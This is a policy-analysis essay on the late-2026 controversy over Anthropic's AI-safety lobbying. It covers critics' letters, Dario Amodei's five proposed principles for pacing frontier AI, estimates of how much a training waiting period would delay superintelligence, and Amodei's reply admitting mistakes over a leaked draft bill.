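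The campaign could still affect legislation. Lawmakers who hear from Anthropic may assume that if the most safety-conscious company is content with a weak bill, safety experts are too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". After such a public split, senators have less excuse for treating the company's endorsement as the community's. Adler added that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to get everyone killed. That claim is second-hand, and those researchers may not have thought Anthropic the most careless, since the company closest to superintelligence may be the most likely to cause a disaster even if it is more careful than the others.

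### Shaya Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, rose to lead a team that built tools for its researchers, and left around the same time as Benton. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, dated November 26, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that Anthropic hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He thinks the company went astray because its people sincerely believe it is more likely than its rivals to do good. That belief, he argues, gives them an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, which makes it harder to justify safety measures that might let a rival overtake it.

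He thought this explained how the company's strategy had changed. At first, Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it saw progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also cited safety policies that had given way to competition, including the dropped promise to pause.

Zarkesh's most original point is that Anthropic's staff have a reason to go on thinking badly of OpenAI. Anthropic justifies pushing ahead partly by saying that others cannot be trusted to lead, so the more charitably its staff view OpenAI, the harder it becomes for them to justify their own work. Zarkesh believes that this low opinion of OpenAI, together with hawkish views about China, has made it harder to agree on a way to slow down. He also thinks Anthropic sped up the race by advancing the frontier,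 putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and building models that Chinese developers could copy.

Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI may be justified even if Anthropic has an incentive to hold it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with the technology. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports that Zarkesh accepts that this distrust has historical reasons. He worries that Anthropic's staff would be slow to notice if OpenAI improved.

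Zarkesh gave the example of OpenAI, which had published figures on how well its models predict text. Companies usually guard this information closely, but OpenAI offered it as a possible basis for pacing AI progress. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch" and thought Amodei had been dismissive in giving it a single sentence in an essay. But he admitted that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that OpenAI might favour it out of self-interest.

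The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's lobbying. Every proposed rule has real flaws, so a company that believes it must stay ahead will always find respectable arguments against the rules that threaten its lead. Zarkesh doubts that even Anthropic can fully separate these arguments from its commercial interests. This may explain the leaked draft better than bad faith does, since its writers could have sincerely worried about government abuse and still left out nearly everything that would have constrained the company. It is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's support of compulsory evaluations in Massachusetts, and Zarkesh himself credits the company for working with politicians on regulation.

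### Reforming Anthropic or withdrawing from it

These critics agreed that the race was dangerous, but they wanted different things done about it.

| Critics | Rules or agreements they wanted | What they asked of AI company staff |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the July letter | An international effort to develop ways to pace AI | Nothing further |
| Benton | Disclosure, minimum standards and independent checks | Nothing specific |
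| Protesters on November 19 | A ban on recursive self-improvement | To stop building it |
| Bengio | A slowdown, though he expects laws to come too late | To leave, if they prioritise safety |
| Signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement | No particular law | Nothing specific |
| Zarkesh | A pacing mechanism that the main companies accept | To talk to people outside and trust rivals more |

Some of these demands complement each other. Zarkesh wants the companies to agree on a pace, but Benton points out that such an agreement could be illegal without legal protection from the government. Benton's independent checks need skilled evaluators, and some people who followed Bengio's advice could become evaluators.

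Others conflict. An evaluator depends on employees who notice problems and are willing to report them, and a mass departure would remove many of them. Former employees and others told Nolan that Anthropic had already struggled at times to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. If the most worried staff left, those who remained would presumably push less hard for strict laws.

Zarkesh wants Anthropic and OpenAI to trust each other, which is also hard to combine with a campaign against one company. The MisAnthropic signatories single out Anthropic, which could send customers and recruits to its rivals. Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has a reply to this. *Anthropic delenda est* argues that Anthropic does the same harm as other AI companies, and does further harm by popularising the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. In her view, discrediting Anthropic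 weakens the excuse for the whole race. That could work if the public turned against all the companies, but the race would continue if people just switched from Claude to ChatGPT.

Much of the disagreement stems from different views on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great if the problem mainly requires competent people who care about safety, because the company could plausibly fix its operational failings. If the problem is much harder than that, he thinks things look grim for everyone. People who agree about every bill Anthropic has lobbied on could therefore still disagree about whether to work there.

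## November and December 2026: Amodei's five principles and his reply to critics

On November 30, twelve days after the MisAnthropic Statement accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", Amodei published an outline of the federal law he wanted. It was much stricter than the draft bill that had leaked from the company in October. About a week later, he replied to a critic on X, admitted mistakes over the draft, and promised that Anthropic would back his new proposals. He also argued that the company had been seeking the strongest laws it could get all along.

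### The five principles

In September, Amodei had argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing disasters could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he turned this argument into proposals for Congress. He still thinks a complete pause is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

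Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes most of the proposals:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models.
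3. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and judge whether its safety practices were adequate and worked as described.
4. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build better ones. A government agency could make the wait longer.
5. Progress would depend on safety. The government could block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

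The embedded evaluators are the biggest change to how outsiders would check a company. An auditor who visits once a year might confirm that the company tested whether its model would help with biological weapons, but an evaluator who works there every day might also notice that the team had argued about the result and then ignored it. Federal examiners have long worked this way inside the largest American banks. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators.

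Amodei wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as commercial releases, through "a well-defined administrative process". On state laws, he wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also opposed any weakening of liability and said obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from being sued.

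In 2025 Amodei would have let a federal transparency standard alone override state laws. He now wants even a strong federal law to leave the states free to go further "in most areas". The words "primarily" and "most" allow for exceptions, and the argument over an actual bill will be about how large those exceptions are.

| | October draft | November essay | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Assessment whenever training or internal use begins | Tied to earlier stages |
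| Testing | Unlicensed evaluators whom developers choose and pay | Government agencies or licensed organisations | Stricter |
| Embedded evaluators | Periodic outside checks | Roughly an employee's access | New |
| Wait before a model helps build its successors | None | 60 to 90 days at first | New |
| Power to block a model | A judge, if Commerce proves an imminent risk | The government, if the risk is unacceptable, through an administrative process | Broader grounds, and perhaps no need for a court |
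| State safety laws | Overridden on the same subjects | Mostly left in force | Largely reversed |

In September, before the leak, Amodei had already proposed embedded evaluators and government involvement in the pace of AI, so the October backlash can't explain those proposals. The backlash more plausibly explains the change on preemption, where criticism had been strongest.

### How much time a waiting period would gain

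The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, but a company that has to wait can keep using its previous model, which is usually only a little worse.

Suppose the old model makes researchers 1.5 times as productive as they would be without AI, and the new one makes them twice as productive. If the company waits 60 days to switch, it does 90 days' worth of unaided research in that time instead of 120. With the new model, it can make up the missing 30 days' worth in 15 days. So the 60-day wait sets it back 15 days, and a 14-day wait would set it back three and a half. The delay recurs with each new model, and it grows if new models are much better than old ones.

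In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the total effect of a waiting period on when artificial superintelligence (ASI) would arrive. Lifland also estimated this effect.

| What the wait would delay | 14-day wait | 60- to 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
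| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Lifland says his figures are the middle of a very wide range. He also made the generous assumption that the wait would apply to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that improved its models in many small steps might never have to wait, unless the law required comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

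In September Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, so Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals in their current form would not gain that much time. But the fifth principle could gain far more time than the fourth, because the government could block a dangerous model for as long as its safeguards were inadequate. The amount of time gained would depend on how officials used this power, which nobody can model very well.

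Anthropic's own commitment is smaller. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety research. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step. The wait he wants for everyone would be four to six times as long. The difference is defensible because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would make them wait too.

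The AI safety community was not very impressed. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 because the slowdown on offer was smaller than he had assumed. Lifland was more positive, calling the delay from a 14-day wait "non-negligible" if Anthropic kept it up, and useful as practice.

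Amodei also revealed that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. They can both be right, since Amodei was describing the effect on Anthropic's position in the race and Lifland the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Investors do not seem to have minded the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters, though the rise may have had other causes.

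### Reactions to the legislative proposals

Critics liked the proposed law more than the voluntary measures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with Amodei about preemption and liability. He would let Congress override state laws on deepfakes, content labels or child safety, but on frontier AI he would accept preemption only for the specific things the federal law already covered. This was a big change from October, when he thought Anthropic's draft was not clearly better than no law.

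Lifland supported the risk assessments, the testing and the embedded evaluators. He also supported letting the government block models, though he expected "many huge problems" with it. The science of measuring AI risk is so immature that officials will have to make contested judgement calls. But he would rather have officials make them than trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own profits.

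He has the same worry about the fifth principle, which requires someone to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its abilities. He would prefer to cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. A cap is cruder because it would also slow harmless research, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe.

Lifland disagrees more deeply with Amodei about how much time the world needs. Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowing down, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate that agreement. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

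Amodei replied that America has a large enough lead over China to take reasonable precautions, and can protect that lead by restricting chip exports. He asked Congress to pass three bills for this purpose. Mowshowitz agreed with him and, based on what he knew of the bills, supported them too. But if Lifland is right that years are required, a lead that allows a 90-day wait is far too short.

In the essay, Amodei admitted that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz also complained, more generally, that Anthropic's idea of the top is "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, Anthropic is speeding up the race in order to pull its rivals towards a standard that is too low. A federal bill supported by Anthropic would fully answer this objection only if it also raised the standard enough.

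### Amodei's reply on X

Around December 6, Amodei posted a reply to a critic who works on AI guardrails and had written an article arguing that Anthropic's lobbying did not match its public positions. The Chinese translation published by 凤凰网 does not name the critic. Amodei thanked the critic and their colleagues for their work but strongly disagreed with them about Anthropic's past and future.

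Amodei promised that Anthropic would support all five elements of his essay, with federal law mainly setting a minimum standard. He expected to disagree with safety advocates about details and about what could pass. He said Anthropic might adjust its proposals as AI advanced and as it learned from trying them voluntarily, but that it would support what it had said it would, and that this would soon be obvious.

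Amodei discussed SB 1047 and SB 53, and then the leaked draft. He said several congressional offices had asked Anthropic to put its June framework into legal language. He told his team to go ahead, he said, to show that Anthropic was serious about the framework and wasn't just using it to look good in public. He thought a federal bill might, for the first time, do more than preempt state laws. He said the draft was not a complete proposal, or even an opening position for the 2027 negotiations. His policy team was working separately on the ideas about pacing, which took longer because they were so new. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, had said the same about pacing in an October post that Mowshowitz quotes.

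Amodei then took responsibility for two mistakes: Anthropic had packaged the text to look like a complete bill, and the preemption in it was too broad. He also disclosed that he had not read the text. He wrote that if it had been a major effort to pass a law, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with legislators in Washington, the way he had worked on SB 1047.

This makes deliberate deception by Amodei less likely, at least over the draft. It is also a strange defence, because the staff who received the document could not have known that Anthropic's chief executive had never read it. Mowshowitz had objected in October that such a text could serve as "a template or anchor", and it could do so no matter how little time Amodei had spent on it.

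Amodei also contradicted himself in the post. He wrote that Anthropic's private advocacy did not differ from what it had published. But in June the company had published a strict condition for preemption, and he had just admitted that the draft's preemption was too broad. It would be more accurate to say that Anthropic meant its private advocacy to match its published positions and failed to check that it did.

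He did not mention several other things critics had objected to, including the instruction that a judge should consider the harm from blocking a model. In the essay he asked for licensed evaluators, which the draft lacked, so he has changed the proposal on that point without saying the old one was wrong. It is unclear whether anyone will correct the draft. Stanciuc reported in October that Anthropic would revise it, but Amodei now isn't sure the company will write any more legislative language. He thinks a looser set of ideas, which legislators could put into their own bills, might work better.

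### Whether a court would make officials stricter

Amodei asked safety advocates not to assume that every disagreement came from Anthropic's commercial interests. He said the company had learned how rules work in practice by training and releasing models, and that rules that sound lenient can turn out to be strict.

His example was the power to block a model. A law could let officials block any model they liked, or it could make them follow a set procedure, such as going to court. Amodei observed that officials with arbitrary power often have no disciplined process for using it and may approve things too easily, even though the first kind of law sounds stricter. He said officials who have to justify themselves to a judge tend to be more rigorous.

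This argument has some merit. An agency that expects a judge to read its reasoning has to hire people who can measure the danger and document it. But under the October draft, Commerce would have had to justify itself only when it wanted to stop a model. If it did nothing, the developer could release the model and no official would have to explain why. Because stopping a model would also mean winning a court case, overworked officials would probably let too many through.

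Congress could get the discipline Amodei wants by making officials give written reasons for both decisions. It could also guard against arbitrary power without requiring a court order in advance. The Food and Drug Administration, which drug companies do not usually consider too lenient, can refuse to approve a drug without asking a judge first. It must follow a detailed procedure, and the company can challenge the refusal afterwards.

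The phrase "administrative process" in Amodei's essay could describe a system like that one or the one in the October draft, so a promise to support blocking power gives little indication of how quickly anyone could use it.

### When asking for less wins more

Amodei mainly defends Anthropic's record by arguing that the company pushed for the strongest laws it thought could pass. Suppose a strong bill would do 100 units of good and has a 10% chance of becoming law, while a weaker bill would do 40 units and has a 50% chance. The strong bill would do 10 units of good on average and the weaker one 20, so someone who cares only about safety should back the weaker bill.

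This assumes that the bills' chances of passing stay the same whatever Anthropic does. If the company's support raised the strong bill's chance to 30%, it would be worth 30 units and the answer would change. In 2024, when Anthropic was still small, Amodei could reasonably treat the larger companies' opposition as fixed. By late 2026, Anthropic was one of the most valuable companies in the world, and its own position strongly affected which bills could pass.

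A concession is also much more valuable when someone has promised a vote, a signature or silence in return. The concessions on SB 1047 did not get it enacted, while those on SB 53 apparently secured another large company's neutrality.

Amodei argues that modest laws lead to stronger ones. He says that passing SB 53 made it possible to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that Anthropic played a key part in Illinois. The Illinois law is good evidence for his argument because it has the same core as SB 53 and adds audits.

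New York is evidence against him, because SB 53 gave Governor Hochul a respectable alternative to the stronger bill her legislature had passed. SB 53 therefore helped lower the standard in New York, though it had helped raise it in Illinois. The likely reason for the difference is that New York's stronger bill needed only her signature, while Illinois had no stronger bill close to becoming law.

By this test, the October draft was badly timed. The FRONTIER Act was already before the House, and the weaker blocking power in Anthropic's draft gave the act's opponents an alternative to ask for. The draft's preemption of state laws made this worse, because preemption makes it much harder for a modest law to lead to stronger ones.

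Lawmakers also tend to compromise between the positions they hear. If they treat Anthropic as the voice of AI safety, what it asks for can become the most that anyone considers reasonable, and they will settle for less. The effect is smaller when other people are visibly asking for more. Even all five of Amodei's principles look moderate next to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026.

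Amodei would reply that an extreme proposal can backfire, as he thinks SB 1047 did by helping to unite opponents of regulation. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) did call the ban's measures some of the most radical in the history of American legislation. But R Street is a free-market think tank and might well have opposed a much milder bill. A real backlash would mean that legislators who would have voted for a moderate bill no longer will, and Amodei does not identify any such legislators in his post.

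Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders have joined calls for AI legislation (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative National Review, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. At least one has some chance, because the White House's own accord with AI companies encouraged something like embedded evaluators.

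Somebody will therefore probably tell Anthropic in 2027 that a bill can pass only if the company makes concessions. Some concessions are much easier to reverse than others. If Congress drops the waiting period but doesn't restrict the states, California or New York can still try to pass one. If Congress keeps the waiting period but bars states from adding to it, and 60 days proves far too short, only Congress can lengthen it.
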